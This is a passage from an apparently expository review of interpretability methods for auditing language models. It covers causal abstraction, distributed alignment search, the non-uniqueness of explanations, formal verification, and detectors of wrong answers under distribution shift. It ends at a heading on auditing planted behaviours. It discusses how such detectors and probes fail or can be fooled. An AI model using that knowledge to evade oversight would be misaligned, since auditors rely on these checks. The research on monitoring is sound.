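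Finding h is the hard part. Networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so searching neuron by neuron often fails. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which multiplies the activation vector by a rotation matrix R to get new coordinates, z = Rh. It replaces the first k of these with the source input's, rotates the vector back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. Researchers originally had to find k by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made it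 part of the training and applied the method to the language model Alpaca. An outsider needs white-box access for any of this, because the search changes activations and computes gradients through the network.

In its first trials, the search found perfect alignments on two tasks. In one, a network was given two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that no set of individual neurons matched these steps, but a rotation revealed them. The other task was to judge whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". A variable for entailment also fitted perfectly, but on closer inspection the researchers could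 break its representation down into the identities of the individual words, so the perfect score didn't establish what the network was representing.

### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", is a simple example of a function that rival algorithms can compute. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm works out "a or b" and "not both a and b", and outputs 1 if the two conditions hold. Another works out "a without b" and "b without a", and outputs 1 if either holds.

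| a | b | a or b | not both | Output | a without b | b without a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures give the same output on every valid input, so querying a network can't show which one it uses. An interchange intervention sometimes can. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping in the source's value for "not both" changes the output of the "but not both" procedure from 0 to 1. The "one without the other" procedure has the same intermediate values on both inputs, so swapping them can't change its output. The intervention separates the two procedures only if the network's activations carry one set of intermediate values and not the other.

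An outsider who only wants to predict the output on these four inputs doesn't need to know which procedure the model uses. But suppose a model refers an invoice to a human whenever exactly one of two fraud checks is positive, and the company then adds a third check. "A or b, but not both" extends naturally to "at least one, but not all", whereas "one without the other" extends to "exactly one". If two of the three checks are positive, the model would refer the invoice under the first rule but not under the second. Neither extension is certain, but an auditor who had chosen the wrong procedure would have reason to expect the wrong decision. The choice between procedures matters for prediction only if they give different outputs on future inputs, as the counting and nesting rules do on certain strings of brackets.

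Procedures that give the same outputs now can also give different outputs after retraining. If further training removed the "not both" step, the "but not both" procedure would compute "a or b" and get (1, 1) wrong. Removing one step of the other procedure would instead make it wrong on one of the two inputs where the answer is 1.

### How many explanations fit a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could try nearly every explanation of how the networks worked. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

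They first worked from the network towards an algorithm. They tried every circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. For each one, they looked for ways to label its neurons with logic gates (such as "and" or "or") that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They then worked in the opposite direction, trying to place the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms in the network. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, with 159 such placements between them.

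These counts need some care because some differences between explanations are minor. In a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues applied the intervention test to all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth. Only four passed, and they were nearly the same explanation. One was "a or b, but not both". Another was "not (both or neither)", which uses the opposites of the same two intermediate values, held in the same neurons. The other two compute XOR and then redundantly check that at least one input is 1. "One without the other" was not among the four.

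The same network had 59 perfect circuits with a total of 114,230 readings, and some of the disagreements among those readings are more fundamental. In one circuit, a neuron's activation was high when both inputs were 0, lower when one was 1, and lowest when both were 1. Because a logic gate has only two values, reading the neuron as a gate requires choosing a threshold. A low threshold makes it a "not both" gate, and a high threshold makes it a "neither" gate. Both choices gave consistent accounts of the whole circuit.

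Larger networks allowed more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts of circuits and readings are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

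Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they might also have fewer rival explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Toy networks can't settle whether explanations of language models are unique, and researchers have since measured non-uniqueness in pretrained language models directly.

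### Maps that can fit anything

Méloux and colleagues kept the maps simple and counted the algorithms that fitted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed maps of any complexity in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs it.

The proof requires that every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations at each layer, so that no information about the input gets lost, and that some pattern at each layer can produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table. It recognises the input from its activation pattern and assigns whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have at that point. When someone swaps in a different value, the map converts the result into an activation pattern that makes the network give the required output. The map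 does the algorithm's work, and the network merely supplies distinguishable patterns and a way to produce outputs. (The other assumptions are that the inputs are countable, as text is, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it solves the task.)

The theorem only shows that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. Their language task used short stories in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a non-linear map, untrained language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%. Sutter and colleagues could also fit the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task.

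The fit depended heavily on how powerful the map was. A model with 410 million parameters learned to do the task only around training step 3,000, but the most powerful map fit nearly perfectly at every stage, even before training began. A linear map, which can only rotate the activations, fit well only as the model became good at the task. That makes the linear result look more informative, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. The dilemma in the paper's title is that allowing non-linear maps makes the test too easy to pass, but forbidding them means missing any variable that a network encodes non-linearly.

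The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that loose definitions of "running a program" make the notion trivial, because with enough freedom in matching physical states to program states, almost anything runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues call the new theorem an even stronger argument of this sort, since it applies to a definition that already requires the right response to interventions.

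### Stricter tests

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues point out that much successful work on language models has assumed that variables are encoded linearly, and they know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks do, so allowing only linear maps relies on an assumption about how a particular model works that could be wrong.

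The bet doesn't fully solve the problem either. The following year, *Parasite Features*, by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network into what looks like a variable the network uses. One direction only distinguishes between inputs, and the other changes the output when someone shifts the network's activations along it.

They describe a network that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. One of its neurons records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let n be −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A linear map could use the coordinates z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g, which are −1 and 0 for "man". Replacing z₁ with +1, the value for "woman", and converting back gives g = 1 and n = z₂ + g = 1. The network now writes "are" after a singular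 subject. Gender appears to determine the verb, but only because the map turned a change in gender into a change in number.

The addition example is more worrying than the rule for English, which nobody would seriously propose. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that it might use a carry variable. Rotations failed to find one, but with a slightly more flexible linear map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activations where swapping values changed the answer by ten, as a carry should. Yet removing this part only reduced accuracy to 98.8%. They could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry wouldn't do. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the removal, but together these results are strong evidence that it doesn't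 normally use this "carry" to add.

Another reply is to require that the fit generalise. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their non-linear map on stories with one set of names and tested it on stories with different names, the IIA was low because the map had memorised its training examples. The false carry, by contrast, worked on held-out sums. Testing on examples that deliberately differ from the training data is therefore a stronger check than testing on held-out examples of the same kind, and an auditor would want it anyway.

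Researchers can also run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. For neural networks, the paper recommends randomising the weights and repeating the analysis, the kind of control that revealed flaws in saliency maps. In a BERT model with random weights, a simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a film review was positive. A result from the trained model therefore counts as evidence only to the extent that it beats the random model's result. This control would have revealed the problem with the non-linear maps that scored 100% on untrained models.

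The paper also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. Probes and sparse autoencoders mostly suffer from underspecification, meaning that the data are compatible with many explanations. Limiting the complexity of explanations helps with this. Interventions mostly suffer from overdetermination, meaning that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Simpler explanations don't help there, since an accurate explanation has to include all of them. Researchers need more targeted interventions to find out how the mechanisms combine.

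### The true mechanism or a useful one

How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Scientific realists want an explanation to describe the actual mechanism, and much of mechanistic interpretability shares this aim, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Instrumentalists only need it to help people predict or control the system. The paper takes a pragmatic position close to instrumentalism. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists successfully use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

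All the explanations of the XOR network match at Marr's computational level, which covers what the network computes, but they differ at the two levels below it. Some describe different algorithms, while others place the same algorithm in different neurons. A realist has to choose between them at both levels. An instrumentalist who wants to predict outputs can ignore the choice wherever it doesn't affect the outputs, but someone who plans to monitor or remove a step has to know which neurons carry it out.

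The two camps have argued over distributed alignment search. Critics objected that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues note that both can be right because they were asking for different things.

Instrumentalism seems the natural view for an outsider, who wants to know what a model will do and has little use for its true mechanism as such, but an instrumentalist who cares about new inputs still faces much of the realist's problem. Explanations that predict well on the inputs already studied are easy to find, and several that fit equally well may disagree wildly on new ones. Geiger and colleagues hold a similar position. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, any algorithm that passes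 the test under some map, since the map gives someone control over the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains much. To predict new behaviour, they argue, an explanation has to describe the algorithm in terms native to how the network works.

This suggests that an auditor doesn't need to find the one true algorithm, as long as every candidate that survives the tests gives the same answer to the question at hand. If the survivors are "a or b, but not both" and "not (both or neither)", the auditor doesn't have to choose between them, because they always give the same answer. If they are "at least one, but not all" and "exactly one", the auditor can next try an invoice on which they differ. If nobody can run that test, the auditor should report that the model might do either. The weakness of this approach is that the right algorithm has to be among the candidates. Méloux and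 colleagues observe that there is no systematic method for choosing which candidates to test, and a language model's procedure for handling invoices may not resemble anything an auditor would think of.

### Checking every input

An auditor might try to prove that no input can make the model misbehave, without explaining the model's decisions. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether any input violates a given property is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Running the network is enough to check a proposed violation. But no known method can always find a violating input, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

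The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine thousands of such conditions so that its output reaches a certain value only if some input satisfies them all. A fast method for checking networks would therefore solve these puzzles, which are a standard example of a hard problem.

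Each ReLU neuron is either on or off. With every neuron's state fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but n neurons have 2^n combinations of states. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, or about 10^90 combinations. The solver could skip most of these combinations, and it proved several safety properties. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be feasible to check. But these networks took only five numbers as input, whereas a language model takes thousands of words and has millions of neurons.

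A good explanation could make the task much easier, because if the network follows a short algorithm, the auditor can check the property on the algorithm instead. But the result applies to the network only if the network matches the algorithm on every input, and proving that requires another check over all inputs. In practice, researchers estimate IIA from a sample. A perfect score on 10,000 random pairs gives the same sort of assurance as 10,000 emails without misconduct, and only for further pairs from the same source. The auditor can use an explanation to decide where to look for failures, but it can't by itself prove there are none.

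### Agents that read each other's programs

In some strategic settings, one agent bases its choice on another's decision procedure, so the procedure itself affects the outcome. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such a case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other's. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because the other player's program would then defect. The drawback is that the texts must match exactly, so two programs that behave alike but compute their answers differently, like the two procedures for XOR, would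 defect against each other.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues relaxed this condition in *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), where the players see only a possibly noisy number indicating how similar they are. Suppose that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5. Both players see the same reading, "similar" or "different", which is correct 90% of the time, and both cooperate only if it is "similar". Each then gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average. A player who switched to always defecting would get only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of similarity, players can reach the same cooperative outcomes as with full access to each other's programs. They also trained simple neural networks that learned to cooperate this way. Neither player has to identify the other's exact procedure,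 as long as the reading usually reflects changes that matter for the game.

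## Experiments that predict behaviour on unseen inputs

Even when several algorithms fit a network, someone who has examined its internals might still correctly guess which one it will follow on new inputs. To test this, researchers need cases where they can check the guess. Li and colleagues created such cases by training hundreds of small networks. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, took an existing language model and changed the wording or format of questions with known answers. Both studies had some success, but their findings seem to conflict on which internal features are worth examining.

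### Two rules for brackets

The bracket networks read a string of up to 40 brackets and either accept or reject it. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. The counting rule accepts a string of n symbols if

o(n) = c(n)

The nesting rule accepts it if, in addition,

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. The two rules disagree on the string "())(":

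| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because by position 3, two brackets have closed but only one has opened.

Li and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 different strings, half of which satisfied both rules and half neither. They varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads per layer, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. For each combination, they trained 15 networks with different random starting weights and data orders, for a total of 270. Every network classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then tested them all on 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the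 nesting rule rejects.

Sixty-six networks accepted all 1,000 strings. Only three rejected all of them, although 28 rejected at least 90%. The one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, and 18 of them accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket, which the researchers hadn't planned for. These 18 can't have been using the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it would have been right only about 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. An auditor deciding between counting and nesting would have been wrong about these networks either way, and their test scores would not have revealed the error.

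### Attention patterns that reveal the rule

An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own pattern of attention. The bracket networks make their decision at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends from that marker to each bracket. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point, as at position 3 above. A head tracks violations on a string if a single threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to the other positions. For example, a head that gave position 3 a weight of 0.7 and every other position 0.1 would pass. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

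These heads come in two main types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations. A sign-matching head attends to the violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

A network can count brackets without marking where their order goes wrong. Li and colleagues therefore expected networks with a hierarchical head, which does mark this, to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as expected. Only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the nesting rule had a hierarchical head, so the prediction missed the rest.

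The researchers also tested predictions on held-out networks. They scored these predictions by AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two nesting networks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two others score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

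| Information used for the prediction | Random held-out networks | Networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention statistics, which include simple quantities such as the largest attention weight and don't use the idea of nesting, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. Someone who knew only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay could predict the behaviour of most networks better than someone who had examined the internals. The internals were more useful only for networks trained with a combination of layers and weight decay that was missing from the sample. Outsiders may well be in that position, because developers often don't reveal how they trained a model, but outsiders would still need similar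 networks for comparison.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each, which learned to turn English statements into questions using a training procedure from earlier work. A model can turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because both are the same "does". The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", whereas moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The researchers looked for attention heads that, just before the question begins, place more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

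Having such a head predicted that a model would follow the main-clause rule, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. The models differed only in their random seeds, so their training settings couldn't have helped predict the rule. The published figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head followed the main-clause rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. Predicting from the heads would have been right for 72% of the models, a small gain over the 67% from always guessing the main-clause rule.

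### Removing the heads that predict the rule

To test whether these heads make a network follow the rule they predict, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to attend equally to all earlier symbols, which erased the patterns but left the rest of the network intact. The networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected if those heads helped carry out the nesting rule. The networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so those heads had been interfering with the nesting rule even though they predicted it. The results were similar when the researchers changed one head at a time, and when they replaced each pattern with its average.

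This reversal appeared only when Li and colleagues classified the heads by what they did on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't know. When the heads were classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. One likely reason is that some heads behave differently on the new strings. All the new strings end with equal totals, so a sign-matching head should attend to the positions that aren't violations. Yet 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the violations on the new ones. An auditor who described such a head accurately on the familiar strings could still have been wrong about what it would do on the new ones, even while correctly predicting the network's answers.

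The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, although it had large effects on new ones. Across the networks, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms may compensate for the missing patterns on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, an auditor who disables a component and sees no change on the test prompts can't conclude that the component is irrelevant on other inputs.

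In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads changed behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so these heads seem neither to promote nor to suppress the main-clause rule. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket networks as "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

The paper compares its approach to correlational studies in genetics that have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor can treat hair colour as a warning sign without believing that it affects how the drug works. Similarly, a network that learns the nesting rule may develop certain heads as a by-product, and these can help identify the rule even if the network doesn't use them to apply it.

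### Whether a language model's answer is correct

Huang and colleagues mostly worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with public weights, and tried to predict whether its answers were correct. Such predictions could be useful even to someone who can run the model, because running it doesn't show whether the answer is right. Their changes to the inputs left the task the same, so they are smaller than a change from email to payments.

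One task asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7.50." If L is the lower bound, U the upper bound and q the price, the correct answer is yes when

(L < q) and (q < U)

Llama answered 96% of such questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 91% when the researchers changed the currency sign, and to 80% when they introduced typos and odd abbreviations, such as "b/t" for "between".

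Following earlier work on how language models solve this task, Huang and colleagues assumed that Llama compares the price with the lower and upper bounds separately. They used distributed alignment search to find the activations that hold each result. The best matches were at the token for the whole-number part of the price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower bound and layers 11 to 12 for the upper bound.

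Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still makes these comparisons when the format is new. Suppose Llama has answered "yes" to a question about whether an item costing £7.50 is between £5 and £10. The check on the lower bound goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and save the activations that hold the result of the lower-bound comparison. If the comparison worked, they should represent "true".
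2. Choose a question in the old format that the model answers correctly, such as whether an item costing $6 is between $8 and $12. The answer is "no", because the price is below the lower bound, though it is also below the upper one.
3. Paste the saved activations into the run on the old question. With both comparisons now true, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes".
4. Repeat this with other old questions, and record how often the model's answer matches the prediction.

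If the pound sign has disrupted the comparison, the saved activations will probably not produce the predicted answer consistently. A low score therefore suggests that Llama's answer to the new question is wrong. Huang and colleagues check the upper bound in the same way, but the model may skip this comparison when the price is already too low, since the answer is then "no" whatever the upper bound is.

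Value probing is cheaper because it doesn't rerun the model on old questions. The researchers train a linear classifier on old questions to read the result of a comparison from the same activations. For a new question, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely result:

score = max(p_true, p_false)

If the classifier gives "true" a probability of 97%, the score is 0.97 and the model's answer is probably right. A score of 0.55 suggests that the activations are close to the boundary between the two results or unlike anything in the old format. Unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, neither of these methods has to learn from examples of wrong answers, which is an advantage when errors are rare.

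However, the value probe would give a wrong answer a high score if the model misread £7.50 as £75 and cleanly represented it as above the upper bound. Counterfactual simulation would have the same problem if the researchers inferred the expected result of the comparison from the model's own answer. They could infer it from the question instead, but then they would already have done the comparison the model was supposed to do.

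### What happened when the questions changed

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks, with two changes to the inputs for each:

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the inputs | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price is within a range | New currency sign; typos | 96% to 91%; 96% to 80% |
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | Names in Chinese; reworded question | 98% to 83%; 98% to 71% |
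| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Template in another language; different worked examples | 90% to 86%; 90% to 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | New labels for the options; a misleading extra option | 65% to 60%; 65% to 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | Longer passages; reworded question | 97% to 96%; 97% to 92% |

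They compared their methods with two common ones. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to the tokens in its answer. The other trains a probe to separate right from wrong answers using the activations at the end of the prompt, whatever their role. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Here the AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

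Results for the price task show how much the change of format mattered:

| Method | Original format | New currency sign |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The ordinary probe was the best of the four in the original format and the worst after the change. In the task with names, rewording the question lowered its score from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. The probe had presumably learned signs of correctness specific to the original format.

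Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. Simulation's advantage was clearest when Huang and colleagues gave Llama two worked examples about cities in one country before asking about a city elsewhere. Llama's accuracy ranged from 89% with examples from Vietnam to 72% with examples from Suriname. Between these cases, the AUC-ROC of the confidence measure fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

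These comparisons change both the method and the features it uses. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on the activations that held the relevant variable, which changes only the features. For the tasks with prices, names and cities, these probes did better than the ones at the end of the prompt on all six changes. After the change of currency sign, for example, they scored 0.693 instead of 0.627. In the other two tasks, the relevant variable was already at the end of the prompt, and the results were nearly identical. So the choice of features helps, but on prices most of the improvement came from the simulation.

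The simulation also relied on knowing how to read the model's answer. The figures in the table come from a version that extracts "yes" or "no" from the output. A version that instead compares the probabilities of the first output tokens scored only 0.624 after the currency change, slightly below the ordinary probe. Knowing the algorithm matters too. For the academic questions, Huang and colleagues knew little about it beyond the multiple-choice format, and simulation did slightly worse than confidence on familiar questions (0.785 against 0.810).

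A detector with a good AUC-ROC can still give an auditor many false alarms, because wrong answers are much rarer in practice than in a balanced test set. Suppose a model answers 91% of questions correctly, and a detector catches 80% of its errors but also flags 20% of its correct answers. In 1,000 answers, it would flag 72 of the 90 errors and 182 of the 910 correct answers, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

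Counterfactual simulation requires the model's answer to the new question and then several more runs on old ones, so it detects errors instead of forecasting them. Value probing can sometimes work before the model answers, but the model still has to process the prompt. An auditor could not use either method to learn in advance which kinds of question will cause trouble. Huang and colleagues tried simulation only on models with up to 13 billion parameters, leaving out Llama's 70-billion-parameter version because of the computation required.

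### Do the two studies conflict?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They found some heads that predicted a rule while working against it, and others that predicted a rule without measurably affecting it.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which networks follow a rule, so any feature that is more common in those networks can help, even if it has no effect on their outputs. Huang and colleagues instead tried to predict which of one model's answers are right. The presence of an attention head doesn't help with this, because the head is there whether the answer is right or wrong. They need a signal that varies between questions along with whatever causes the errors, and a feature that affects the answer is more likely to do that than one that doesn't.

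The two claims would conflict only if they implied opposite results for the same experiment. Researchers could, for instance, train many versions of Llama and try to predict which ones can handle a new currency sign. If unused features predicted this better than the comparisons that produce the answer, Huang and colleagues' conclusion would not extend from single answers to whole models. Neither study ran such an experiment.

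The two studies' results are also more alike than their conclusions, because in both, a feature's effect on the output could be a poor guide to what it predicts. Removing the sign-matching heads' patterns changes the network's answers on new strings, but the heads push those answers in an unexpected direction. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

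The heads in the question-forming models are the best counterexample to the idea that predictive features must be ones the model uses. This evidence isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might compensate when researchers remove a head. The heads also predicted the rule only modestly well. The word "only" in Huang and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for predicting single answers, but it is still too strong as a claim about interpretability in general.

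An auditor with one commercial model is in a situation closer to that of Huang and colleagues, but lacks their knowledge of the algorithm. An auditor of an open model with hundreds of fine-tuned versions could try Li and colleagues' approach and look for features that correlate with good or bad behaviour across versions. When competing explanations pass interchange interventions about equally well, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one whose features better predict correct answers. That would give researchers some evidence beyond the interventions they used to find the explanation.

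### A competition on robust reasoning

A competition now under way combines the two kinds of prediction by having entrants predict which models will still solve which problems after a change. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes this contest on AI systems' internals as a companion to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual contest for AI systems that solve difficult mathematical problems. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the proposal as one of its 16 competitions for the year.

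Entrants receive a problem X, a model M that solves it correctly, and a type of change Δ. Their method S has to predict whether the model will still succeed:

S(X, M, Δ) = 0 if M gets most of the changed versions of X wrong, and 1 otherwise

The changes include rewording a problem, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant information, inserting typos, and removing a premise so that no solution exists. To produce many versions with known answers, the organisers write a short program for each problem that solves it for any valid numbers. In one geometry problem, the program computes the answer from the lengths of a triangle's three sides.

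Štefánik and colleagues found that renaming the variables in one problem lowered a Qwen3.5 model's accuracy from 60% to 20%, and that rewording another lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. They chose these examples to show that such changes can mislead strong models, so the examples don't indicate how often this happens.

The plan is to use 150 problems for training and 30 secret ones for testing, each with at least eight models, which gives roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The test cases provide less evidence than 240 independent cases would, because they share only 30 problems. Entrants can examine the models' weights and activations, which is far more access than most outsiders get to a commercial model. They can also apply for up to 10,000 hours on powerful H200 processors.

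The final results are due on 1 December 2026, but the organisers have published preliminary scores for two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the input reached up to 58.37% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached up to 69.23%. The margins of error are wide, at 7.5 and about 10 percentage points, and the probe's result is barely above chance. Confidence was also a strong baseline for Huang and colleagues on familiar questions.

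A high score in the competition won't necessarily show that interpretability works. Entrants may use any statistics about a model's outputs as well as its internals. They also get an hour per problem on eight processors, and the published rules don't clearly forbid rewording the problem and running the model again. Štefánik and colleagues expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to identify fragile reasoning, but acknowledge that this is an assumption. To measure how much the internals help, they would have to compare the best entries with methods that use only outputs.

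The Fields Model Initiative's competition website, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes the task as telling which AI "truly understands the problem". The labels measure only whether the model's answers survive a particular set of changes, which is arguably more useful for an outsider to predict.

### Forecasts before the answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tries to predict whether a model's answer will be right before the model has committed to it. The model is looped, meaning it passes its activations through the same layers several times. The author gave it about 600 logic questions and trained probes on its activations over the prompt and the first 16 to 128 tokens of its response. On an initial set of questions, adding the activations to simpler information greatly improved the predictions.

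The visible text or the difficulty of the questions could also explain this improvement. A probe might do well just by recognising long questions, which anyone can do without access to the activations. The paper therefore compares the probes, on a second set of questions, with a baseline that uses prompt length, proof depth, and the number of variables, facts and rules.

An auditor would want to go further and predict which untried inputs a model will fail on. Li and colleagues cite one example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), in which Gurnee and colleagues studied how a language model performs a counting task. They used the model's attention patterns to predict a specific way it could fail, and they constructed an input, which they compare to a visual illusion, to test the prediction. This required a detailed account of how the model performs one narrow task, but not hundreds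 of similar networks.

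## Auditing games with planted behaviours

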